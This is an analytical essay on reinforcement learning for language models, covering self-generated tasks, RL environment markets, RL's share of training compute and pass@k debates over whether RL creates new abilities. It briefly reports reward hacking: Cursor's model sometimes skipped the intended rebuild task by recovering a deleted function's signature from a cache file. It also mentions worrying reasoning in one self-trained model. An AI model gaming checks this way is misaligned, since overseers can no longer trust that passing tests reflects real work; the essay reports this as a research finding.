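The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks that the model can still sometimes solve. If the model attempts each task eight times, a task it solves four times earns 0.5, and one it solves once earns 0.875. Tasks that it always or never solves earn nothing, because the model would learn little from them.

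The Absolute Zero Reasoner scored on average 1.8 points higher across mathematics and coding than earlier models trained on human-curated questions. It practised only on code, but two versions with 7 billion weights gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics.

However, Zhao and colleagues started from models that had already been through pretraining, and the gains depended on the starting model. Base models specialised in code improved by 5.7 points at 3 billion weights, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. The kind of pretraining seemed to matter too. One of these code models began 3.6 points behind a general model in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead after both were trained with the same RL method. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that what a model learned from human text affects how much it can gain from practice.

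The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle refers only to the RL stage. Even at that stage, people chose Python, defined the types of task and wrote the reward formula. The researchers noticed that a version built on Meta's Llama 3.1 occasionally produced worrying reasoning, and they called for more work on safety during training. Nobody had chosen the tasks this version trained on, but it isn't clear whether that caused the worrying reasoning.

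### What people supplied to each system

| System | Human text in pretraining | Human examples after pretraining | Tasks | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | None | None | Games against itself | Rules of Go |
| AlphaZero | None | None | Games against itself | Rules of chess, shogi and Go |
| AlphaProof | About 300 billion tokens | About 300,000 proof steps | About 1 million human problems, translated into 80 million statements | Lean |
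| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 14.8 trillion tokens | None | Set questions in mathematics, coding and logic | Known answers and test cases |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | Yes, through its base model | None | Its own, in formats that people defined | Python |

Pretraining text, worked examples and human-written tasks are each missing from at least one row. These omissions depend on each other, so they don't show that a future system could do without all three and still be general. AlphaZero could do without text because it only had to choose from a list of legal moves. The Absolute Zero Reasoner could write its own tasks because its base model had already learned Python from code that people wrote.

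None of the five is a general agent trained without human text. The two that used no text can only play board games, and the others all began with pretraining. To establish the independence claim, someone would have to build a general agent without using human text, and Ineffable Intelligence says it is trying to do this.

The last column is also easy to overlook, because people wrote the rules of chess and built Lean and Python long before anyone used them for training. Using these checks took the researchers very little work, so the systems look more independent of people than they would in a field where someone had to build the check first.

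### Why tasks must be checkable and repeatable

RL can be impractical even when a task can be checked automatically. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that the task must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of an agent can attempt it in parallel, in a simulator that developers can reset and that always responds the same way.

Coding fits this description. A developer can take a software project with a missing feature, make a thousand identical copies and run an agent on each one. Online shopping does not fit, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through, because Amazon would soon detect and block a thousand agents trying the same checkout. Developers can build imitations of popular websites and applications instead, but Patel says this currently takes a lot of labour.

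Identical copies of the environment matter because the training update compares attempts at the same task. Suppose one agent fails to buy an item because another agent has just bought the last one. The update would then discourage whatever the first agent did, even if it did everything right. When every attempt starts from the same state in a predictable environment, differences in reward come from the agents' choices.

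The number of attempts needed is another obstacle. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run took about 5.3 million. A developer can't have an agent fight 5 million court cases or start 5 million businesses. Each attempt might take months or years, and nobody can rerun it with one decision changed to see its effect.

Slow evaluation can be a problem even when a task is checkable and repeatable. In 2025, Guo and colleagues had so far made little use of large-scale RL for software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long. They thought they could fix this, for example by running the evaluations in parallel with the training.

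Computer use has improved more slowly than coding, but this isn't a clean test of Patel's argument because two other factors could also explain it. He acknowledges that models see much less good visual material than text in pretraining, and that video fills the context window quickly. He also expects computer use to improve rapidly once models can build accurate copies of websites and applications themselves.

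AI developers hope that agents trained on millions of repeatable tasks will pick up general skills, such as recovering from mistakes, and apply them to tasks that no one can copy, such as running a business or winning an election. Patel considers it an open question whether they will. If the skills don't transfer, agents will need to learn from far fewer attempts than they do now.

Much ordinary work has no automatic check. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent working in the real world gets plenty of experience but has no program to judge whether its actions did what the user wanted. A spreadsheet can open without errors and still calculate something other than what the user asked for. Unit tests help with code, but only for the requirements that someone thought to test.

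### The market for expert-made tasks

When a check or an environment doesn't exist, someone has to make it. This is the business of the start-ups that Epoch AI describes, and larger data companies now do it too. Chetan Rane runs the product side of the RL environment business at Scale AI, which helps AI developers train their models. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that more than half of Scale's training work involved RL, up from "probably less than a quarter" six months earlier.

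This is Scale's rough estimate of demand for its own product. It describes the work customers bring to Scale, which could change much faster than the training itself, so it doesn't support the article's broader headline. It does, however, fit with what Epoch AI's interviewees said.

Kantrowitz also reports that, to teach a model to use banking websites, trainers have to build an imitation that allows for almost every step a user might take. Rane said that models generalise from this practice to some extent, but with fundamental limitations. If so, developers will need a great many such environments. Rane's company would benefit from that, although he was admitting a weakness in the method it sells.

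In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel cites job listings from the data companies Mercor and Surge. The companies were looking for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic merger documents, and consultants to write market research templates. According to Patel, each skill requires at least hundreds of experts, who write examples and rubrics (scoring guides) and explain their reasoning. He says the industry earns billions of dollars a year but gives no source. The job listings are good evidence that companies want this material, but they don't show how much it improves the models.

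He explains the demand by saying that RL needs some successes to start from, and expert examples make them more likely. Models also need much more material than people do. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while the most advanced models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. By those figures, the models train on at least 50,000 times as much language as a person takes in.

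The total amount of human work can increase even as each piece of it yields more training data. AlphaProof's developers got about 80 formal statements from each human-written problem, and the system could attempt each statement many times. Writing one good task therefore produces much more training data than writing one worked solution for a model to imitate.

People may not always have to make most of the tasks. A model translated AlphaProof's problems, and the Absolute Zero Reasoner wrote its own. But this automation has worked best where Lean or Python could check the result, and there is no such check for a merger document. I expect that kind of work to need experts for longer, at least to decide what counts as a good result.

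### Are users' corrections experience or human data?

People who use an AI product also provide feedback, and developers don't have to hire them. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel complains that AI laboratories waste most of this feedback, since a model is used in real organisations and makes real mistakes only after its release. Echo is an attempt to use this feedback, and Dong and colleagues tested it on a coding assistant at the Chinese company Tencent.

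The assistant suggests code to fill a gap at the user's cursor, and the user can accept, edit or ignore the suggestion. Echo waits until the user has finished with that part of the file and records the code that ended up in the gap. A language model trims this code to the length of a useful suggestion, and further checks remove mistakes, passwords and malicious code. The developers then fine-tune the assistant to produce the trimmed code when given the same gap.

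The service had more than 10,000 daily users, who made an average of 273 requests each, or over 2.7 million a day, but Dong and colleagues used only 50,000 carefully selected examples for their main experiments. Over five months, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company, it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%.

Echo trains the model to stay silent at times, which could raise the assistant's acceptance rate because it makes fewer, safer suggestions. That probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because the share of users' code that came from the assistant also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%. The researchers kept improving their data processing during those months, so it's hard to say how much any one part of the method contributed.

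Dong and colleagues present Echo as a step from human data to experience, and this description has some merit. The examples come from situations the assistant faced, and the final code had to be good enough for a professional to keep. Silver and Sutton also count people as part of an agent's environment.

Even so, I think the corrections are mostly human data. The assistant learns by imitating the final code, with the same kind of loss as in pretraining. If a user ignores a suggestion and writes something else, Echo trains on what the user wrote, which would have been much the same without the suggestion. Dong and colleagues say that users supply the knowledge the agent is missing. Echo is therefore an efficient way to collect human knowledge, but it is weak evidence that a model can get beyond that knowledge.

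Cursor's approach is closer to learning from experience, because it turns users' reactions into rewards for the model's own actions. If the model tries something no user would have thought of and it works, training can make that action more likely. Imitating corrections can do this only if a user happens to keep the new idea.

Dong and colleagues suggest that this kind of data could eventually matter more than pretraining on public text, because most professional work is never published. They have not shown this, but if they are right, learning from deployment could bring more human writing into training instead of less. A filter applied only to the pretraining corpus would miss that writing. Developers could screen the corrections too, as Echo already does for passwords and malicious code, but they would have to keep screening for as long as the model learns from its users.

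## How much of training is now reinforcement learning?

The volume claim is the easiest of the three to test because it concerns quantities that developers could publish, though few do. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, whose reinforcement learning used about 5% as much chip time as its base model's pretraining. In February 2026, Cursor claimed that one of its coding models had used more compute in post-training than in pretraining. For the largest general-purpose models, outsiders estimate that reinforcement learning uses anywhere from under 5% as much compute as pretraining to roughly the same amount.

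### Operations, money and tokens

RL's share of training depends on how training is measured. Some people measure compute, which can mean arithmetic operations, chip time or money, and others count tokens.

A language model does about two operations per active weight for each token it generates. Training on a token takes about six, because it also involves working backwards through the network to find how each weight should change. In RL, the model generates every attempt, but the developer may train on only some of them. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, therefore estimated in an April 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that RL takes between two and six operations per weight per token. The total is closer to eight if the trainer processes every finished attempt again from the start.

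RL looks larger when measured in money, because chips are inefficient at generating text. A model writes one token at a time, so its chips spend much of their time fetching data from memory instead of calculating. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, assume that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and RL only 5% to 20%. This fraction is called utilisation, and they use it to convert operations into cost:

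cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Suppose that pretraining and RL each take 10²⁴ operations on Nvidia's H800 chip, which has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for about $2 an hour. With utilisation in the middle of each range, the result is:

| | Pretraining | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| Utilisation | 25% | 12.5% |
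| Chip-hours | 1.12 million | 2.25 million |
| Cost | $2.2 million | $4.5 million |

In this example, RL accounts for half of the operations but two thirds of the cost. Its share of the cost could be anywhere from 43% to 88% across the two utilisation ranges. The appendix to the same analysis uses a lower utilisation range for RL, 1% to 10%. At 5% utilisation, RL would account for 83% of the cost.

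The formula counts only the model's own calculations, so it leaves out the computing that RL needs to run the environments. In *MemComposer* (2026), a small experiment with models of 4 billion and 8 billion weights, generating and simulating the attempts took 69% to 91% of the time in each training step. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes clusters that each manage hundreds of thousands of virtual machines, any of which can run a browser and a full set of programming tools.

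Published figures for RL's share of training nearly always describe a model's final training run, so they give little idea of how much RL a company does overall. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The figures for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest of the spending went on work such as experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

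RL is also hard to separate from the rest of training. Post-training includes fine-tuning on written examples, so its share of training overstates RL's. But *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Dylan Patel, 2026) reports that developers also feed records of old RL attempts back into earlier stages of training, so some data from interaction ends up in what looks like pretraining.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to Composer 2.5

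The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining and 5,000, or 0.2% as much, for post-training. According to an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), training R1-Zero from the V3 base model took about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, or about 101,000 chip-hours. R1 itself took another 80 hours on the same number of chips, and creating its fine-tuning data took 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, or 5.5% of the pretraining figure. At $2 per chip-hour, that is roughly $0.3 million, compared with $5.3 million for pretraining.

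The estimate for R1-Zero depends heavily on the measure. Its reinforcement learning run used under 1.5% as many tokens as pretraining but 3.8% as much chip time. Neither figure includes DeepSeek's earlier experiments on a smaller model.

xAI made a much bigger claim in July 2025, when its launch announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), described RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that the company used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. But xAI published no absolute numbers, and "at pretraining scale" could describe the size of the cluster as easily as the total compute. The idea that RL had caught up with pretraining comes from a chart in the launch video. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, takes the chart to suggest this, which is a reasonable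 inference, but one based on a company's promotional material.

Other developers seem to have been far behind. Kourabi and Patel estimated in January 2026 that Google had probably used less than 5% as much compute to post-train Gemini 2.5 Pro as to pretrain it. They thought Google had raised this ratio for Gemini 3, but that it was still low compared with other laboratories. They put the Chinese developer Qwen at around 5%. Neither company has confirmed the analysts' estimates. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an openly developed model, provides firmer evidence. Pretraining took most of the model's chip-hours, while post-training took about nine days, even though the team ran each stage several times to find good settings.

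The highest figures come from Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026), which says the company scaled RL 20 times further than for Composer 1 on the same pretrained model, and used more compute for post-training than for pretraining the base model. Cursor didn't name the base model or publish the compute figure for either stage. If it was comparing chip time, RL's low chip utilisation could account for part of the result.

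Cursor disclosed that the next two versions started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor says that 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, went into "additional training and RL". The other 15% was presumably Moonshot's, which would mean Cursor used nearly six times as much compute as Moonshot. But the 85% isn't RL's share alone, because Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* also describes continued pretraining, in which the model keeps learning to predict text before RL begins. For Composer 2, that text was mostly code.

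| Model | Post-training compute relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 0.2% | DeepSeek's chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 5.5% | DeepSeek's chip-hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Under 5% | Kourabi and Patel's estimate |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | About 100% | Ord's reading of xAI's chart |
| Composer 1.5 (February 2026) | Over 100% | Cursor's statement, without numbers |
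| Composer 2.5 (May 2026) | About 570%, including continued pretraining | Inferred from Cursor's 85% |

The trend is clearly upwards, but the last two rows describe models specialised in coding. At least one of them was built on someone else's base model, so its developer didn't have to do the pretraining and could spend nearly all its own compute on later training.

The table is little help for closed general-purpose models in 2026. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached equality but were "probably not far off". This is hard to reconcile with Kourabi and Patel's low estimate for Google. Pope suggested in April 2026 that a developer might split its compute equally among pretraining, RL and serving users, since total costs are often lowest when the parts are about equal. He said this was guesswork, because the laboratories have information he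 doesn't.

The volume claim is probably true of some coding models, if Cursor's account is accurate. It was false of DeepSeek's and Google's models in early 2025, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell whether it is true of the most capable models of 2026.

### Ord's case that RL is running out of room

Ord argues that RL compute can't keep growing as it has, because each further improvement takes too much compute. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published in 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. One plots scores on a mathematics competition against the compute used for RL, and the other plots them against inference compute, which the model uses while answering. Both charts show compute on a logarithmic scale and cover about a hundredfold increase.

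Over that range, more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. More RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points for each tenfold increase. Since each tenfold increase in RL compute adds roughly half as many points, Ord reasons that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same improvement, so matching a 100-fold increase in inference compute would take a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

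Ord's estimate is a rule of thumb. The rounded scores imply that going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,300 times more RL compute (60 / 16.5 ≈ 3.6 factors of ten). Ord also checked his estimate against a later chart covering o1 and its successor o3, where the score rose from about 26% to 88% over four factors of ten. That rate implies about 7,400 times more compute for the same 60-point gain. All of these figures are large enough to support his argument.

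Ord found a similar pattern in the number of tokens models need. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much RL as o1, and o3 could match o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, which would fit another tenfold increase in RL. But Ord has no disclosed figure for GPT-5's RL compute, so the second comparison is much weaker evidence.

If RL is so inefficient, why did it produce such impressive gains? Ord's answer is that it started from almost nothing. If RL costs r times as much as pretraining, increasing it tenfold multiplies the total training cost by

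(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

If reinforcement learning (RL) costs 1% as much as the rest of training, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total cost by only 9%. If RL costs as much as the rest of training, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord estimates that by November 2025 the industry had scaled RL about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would raise the total cost by nearly the same factor, which nobody could afford.

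He expects that a further 10- or 100-fold increase may bring one or two more jumps in reasoning ability. After that, he thinks developers will have to rely on inference, with models using more tokens for each answer. He argues that much of the benefit of RL already came from using more tokens. In a comparison of two Claude models, RL improved the score somewhat at a fixed number of tokens, but letting the newer model reason for about 30 times longer improved it more.

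### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds to Ord and agrees that, for tasks a model can already solve with more thinking, adding inference is often more efficient than adding RL. But it considers the 10,000-fold figure unreliable, because the figure depends on slopes from a small number of data points and OpenAI has not released many details that could affect those slopes. Ord found a version of the o1 chart with relative compute marked on the axis, which answers part of this objection, but almost all his evidence comes from one company, and most of it from one kind of test.

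The more important objection is that RL methods improve. Epoch AI points to a study of RL scaling in which a newer method, Scaled RL, gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as GRPO. The experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so the result may not carry over to larger models. Still, OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a tiny part of the budget. Epoch AI also thinks developers have since got better tasks and environments, and have put much of their effort into new subjects instead of pushing mathematics and coding as far as possible.

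The reply also disputes the idea that inference will remain expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Because GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token, the cost fell by a factor of about three over those eight months. Using several kinds of evidence, Epoch AI estimates that the cost falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. If this decline continues, developers can have models generate many more training attempts for the same money.

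A newer data point comes from Cursor, whose Composer 1.5 had 20 times as much RL as Composer 1 on the same pretrained model. *Composer 2 Technical Report* reports that Composer 1.5 scored 6.2 points higher on Cursor's internal benchmark, 7.9 points higher on Terminal-Bench and 9.0 points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual. That is about 5 to 7 points for each tenfold increase in RL. These gains aren't directly comparable with Ord's 16.5 points, because the tests differ and Cursor made other changes between the versions. But they are steady and require large increases in RL, which is roughly what Ord would predict.

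### Where the share might settle

Even if RL keeps getting more compute, it need not take an ever-larger share. Suppose that each tenfold increase in pretraining compute P adds a fixed amount a to a model's ability, and each tenfold increase in RL compute R adds b:

ability = a log₁₀ P + b log₁₀ R + constant

For any fixed budget, the best ratio of RL to pretraining is R/P = b/a. Ord suggests that an improvement that takes 100 times more pretraining, about the difference between successive GPT generations up to GPT-4, would take roughly a million times more RL. On that estimate, six factors of ten in RL match two in pretraining, so b/a is one third and RL should get a quarter of the training budget. If better methods doubled b, RL's share would rise to 40%.

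This crude model assumes that the two kinds of training contribute independently, and Ord calls his comparison with pretraining an educated guess. The value of b will also differ between tasks. A company that sells a coding assistant can expect to gain more from RL on coding than a company that needs its model to do everything. This could explain why Cursor's share is so high, in which case general models won't necessarily follow. Cursor is also now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, so it evidently sees value in more pretraining.

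The supply of tasks could also limit growth. Kourabi and Patel describe a project that started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, less than 5% of the original number. By their account, DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub for its V3.2 model. Existing tasks also become too easy as a model improves.

Cursor ran into this problem with Composer 2.5 and responded by creating harder tasks during the run. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one method, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it and pass the original tests. The model sometimes avoided the intended work, for instance by recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, so developers who use more RL compute also need better checks.

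### Compute and the origin of abilities

A training stage that uses a large share of the compute doesn't necessarily produce a large share of a model's abilities. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's scores rose greatly from training that took 3.8% as much chip time as pretraining, while Composer 1.5 gained less than ten points on each test from a stage that reportedly used more compute than pretraining.

Kourabi and Patel claim that OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series all used the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, about 18 months of progress in OpenAI's flagship models came from post-training. This would be good evidence that RL can drive improvement, but those models all depended on what GPT-4o had learned from text as well. We can't tell from the compute figures how much of the improvement was new ability added by RL and how much was ability GPT-4o already had that RL brought out, which is the subject of Yue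 and colleagues' dispute.

The measured improvement also depends on the test. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's internal benchmark, against 36.0% for Kimi K2.5, the model it started from. On SWE-bench Multilingual it scored 73.7%, barely above the 73.0% that Moonshot reports for Kimi K2.5. In Cursor's own setup, however, Kimi K2.5 scored only 65.1% on that test. Some of the improvement must also come from continued pretraining on code, and Cursor hasn't published separate results for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

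A smaller experiment by Cursor suggests that the stages depend on each other. The researchers gave three copies of a Qwen model with 30 billion weights different amounts of continued pretraining on code. They then fine-tuned each copy on a small set of examples and put it through an identical RL run. The copies that had become better at predicting code earned higher rewards after the same number of RL steps, so the differences came from what they had learned from text beforehand.

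## Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

RL sometimes gives a language model an ability that its base model effectively lacked. The clearest cases come from small experiments in which the model already had the component skills and occasionally combined them correctly by chance. More often, RL makes a model reliable at problems it could already solve once in a while. This evidence is not enough to support the source claim that most new ability will come from interaction and not from human text.

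### Measuring what a model can do in many attempts

On an ordinary test, a model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts looks almost the same as a model that never solves it. Researchers tell them apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Take a test with two problems. A base model solves each of them 5% of the time. After RL, the model solves problem A 90% of the time and never solves problem B. The average scores are:

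| | p on A | p on B | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5% | 96% |
| After RL | 0.9 | 0 | 45% | 50% |

The base model overtakes the RL-trained model at the 14th attempt. The RL-trained model is the better choice for a single answer, but only the base model can ever solve problem B.

In practice nobody knows p, so researchers generate a larger number of attempts, n, and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate the chance that a random selection of k attempts would include at least one correct one:

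pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 128 attempts are correct, pass@64 is about 75%.

### Base models catch up

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossing in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. They mainly compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion to 32 billion weights, to RL-trained versions, most of which other teams had released. The RL-trained models did better on the first attempt. But on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the largest base model scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts at a problem.

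The researchers also trained a 7-billion-weight model themselves, using 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others as training went on:

| RL steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model gained 18 points on the first attempt and lost about 5 points, or roughly 43 problems, at 256 attempts. Most of the gain came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss came later.

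Yue and colleagues then looked at individual problems. On AIME 2024, the mathematics competition also used to test R1-Zero, a 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On about 50 consecutive programming problems, another RL-trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, but failed to solve four that the starting model had solved.

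They conclude that the reasoning in the RL-trained models was already present in the base models. As further evidence, they measured the probability that the base model assigned to the RL-trained model's answers, and found that the base model was quite likely to write those answers itself. This test covered only two problems, so it adds little to the pass@k results.

The loss of coverage is also less consistent than the headline finding suggests. On MATH500, an easier set of problems, models trained with six different RL algorithms all did slightly better than the base model at 256 attempts (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%), though there was hardly any room for improvement. Even so, there is stronger evidence that RL adds little at large k than that it takes abilities away.

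These models were large enough to learn more than RL had taught them. A 7-billion-weight model fine-tuned on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues suggest that the base model's tendencies limit the search, because an attempt that departs far from them is usually nonsense and gets no reward. In their experiments, the model gave a single answer, which was checked once. They think agents with longer interactions, as Silver and Sutton envision, might do better.

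### Are the base models guessing?

A high pass@k can come from luck. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such luck explains the crossing. They counted an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. There were too many solutions for people to read, so a smaller model from DeepSeek judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked its reliability by hand. Under this rule, a 32-billion-weight Qwen model trained with RL stayed ahead of its base model for every k they tried, up to 1,024.

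They also explain why RL should improve the reasoning when the reward depends only on the answer. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. If a share q of the attempts contain sound reasoning, then in a large group the average advantage of a sound attempt is

(1 − q)(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever α is greater than β, so training makes sound reasoning more common. However, the result assumes that rewards within the group differ, and it concerns reasoning that the model already produces. If q is zero, the model has no sound attempts to reinforce.

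Guessing probably explains part of the crossing, but not all of it. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve. In a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had sound solutions for 5 of 6 problems, and the RL-trained model for 4 of 6. These samples are small, but they give no sign that the base model relied more on lucky guesses than the RL-trained model did.

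Programming is a better test because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck. The evidence from it conflicts. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing in code, but Wen and colleagues cite another team whose RL-trained model kept its lead on a recent programming benchmark.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* also shows gains from RL. On a held-out set of coding tasks, both the average score and the best score from several attempts rose throughout training. Cursor concludes that RL did more than reweight solutions the model already had. The tasks involve many steps of interaction, so the result fits Yue and colleagues' hope for agents. But testing a modest number of attempts can't rule out that the original model would overtake the RL-trained one if both had more. In the two-problem example, the RL-trained model leads only for the first 13 attempts.

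### Longer training

Another reply is that most experiments stopped too early. ProRL, a paper on prolonged RL, suggests that earlier runs covered a single subject and ended before the model could explore enough. Its method trains a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer and on more varied tasks, with several measures to keep the model's answers from becoming too alike.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tested that claim question by question. Four of the paper's eight authors had also worked on ProRL, so this wasn't a hostile review. For each question, they recorded whether a model found at least one correct answer before and after RL, allowing between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts in these comparisons:

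| Model | Solved before and after | Solved only after RL | Solved only before RL | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron, 7 billion weights | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion weights | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

In every row, RL lost more questions than it gained. Some of this is noise, since a question that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts may appear in one column or another by chance. Chance could easily explain the difference between 16 and 23, but much less easily the difference between 48 and 175.

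But the raw counts make RL look worse than it was. The starting model for ProRL's second version solved 2,563 of the questions and missed 841, so it had three times as many questions to lose as to gain. After RL, the model failed 6.8% of the questions it had previously solved and solved 5.7% of those it had missed. By this measure, prolonged RL removed some abilities and added others at roughly equal rates. It wasn't confined to what the starting model could do, at least within thousands of attempts.

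On puzzles in the same study, ProRL's advantage sometimes disappeared with more attempts, sometimes reversed and sometimes lasted. On a graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL raised the share of questions solved on the first attempt from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both models solved everything. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% on the first attempt, compared with 4% for the original model, but after 1,024 attempts it had solved 30% and the original model 40%. On three others, including a harder version of graph colouring, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested.

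Wu and colleagues also trained the same base model on the same mathematics dataset using either RL or fine-tuning on worked solutions. RL reduced the net number of questions solved on four of six tests, while fine-tuning reduced it on none. On Minerva, RL scored higher on the first attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but fine-tuning scored higher after 256 attempts (66.9% against 55.2%). The worked solutions gave the model methods it hadn't found through practice.

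### Why RL needs an occasional success

The usual update compares attempts within a group, so a group in which every attempt fails produces no learning signal. The chance that a group of G attempts includes at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and the group has 64, this is

1 − 0.9999⁶⁴ ≈ 0.0064

So only about 0.6% of groups, or about one in 157, contain a success. The developer also pays for the other 99.4%, which provide no information about how to solve the problem. When a success does appear, its advantage is about +7.9, so training strongly reinforces it.

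A small change in the success rate can greatly change how many groups contain a success. At one success in 100 attempts, 47% of groups contain at least one. This suggests how RL could build up an ability that the base model practically lacked. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate on a hard problem from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the hard problem starts to provide a regular training signal. A good range of difficulty may therefore matter more than the number of attempts.

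Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, designed a method to address this problem. They first give a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find which ones it rarely or never solves. A teacher model then writes solutions to a few problems near the limit of what the model can solve, and the researchers fine-tune the model on those solutions. Next, they train the model with RL on problems chosen to be hard but solvable. They repeat this cycle three times, using a total of 60 to 103 teacher solutions per model.

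Across five models and three mathematics tests, this raised the average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the starting models had failed to solve in 256 attempts. They also failed to solve 38 problems that the starting models had solved.

This study is the most direct answer to Yue and colleagues, but it is limited as evidence for the source claim because it is hard to say how much RL added. The teacher's solutions supplied some of the new reasoning, and the study doesn't compare its method with fine-tuning on those solutions alone.

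The starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five starting models is a DeepSeek model that Wen and colleagues used as a judge because they considered it powerful. In Cai and colleagues' tests, it solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts. The set-up may have held it back, for example by limiting the length of answers. If so, the models could already solve some of the "unsolved" problems before reinforcement learning.

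In the same study, ordinary RL raised one Qwen model's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, but lowered a Llama model's pass@256 on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%. Whether RL expands or narrows what a model can do evidently depends heavily on the model.

### Combining skills the model already has

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that there is no single answer to whether RL creates new abilities. The answer depends on whether the model can carry out each step of a solution and whether it ever produces a complete solution by itself. If it does both, RL can make it produce that solution more often. If it can carry out the steps but rarely combines them, RL may or may not start to improve it. If it can't carry out some of the steps, it probably needs other training first.

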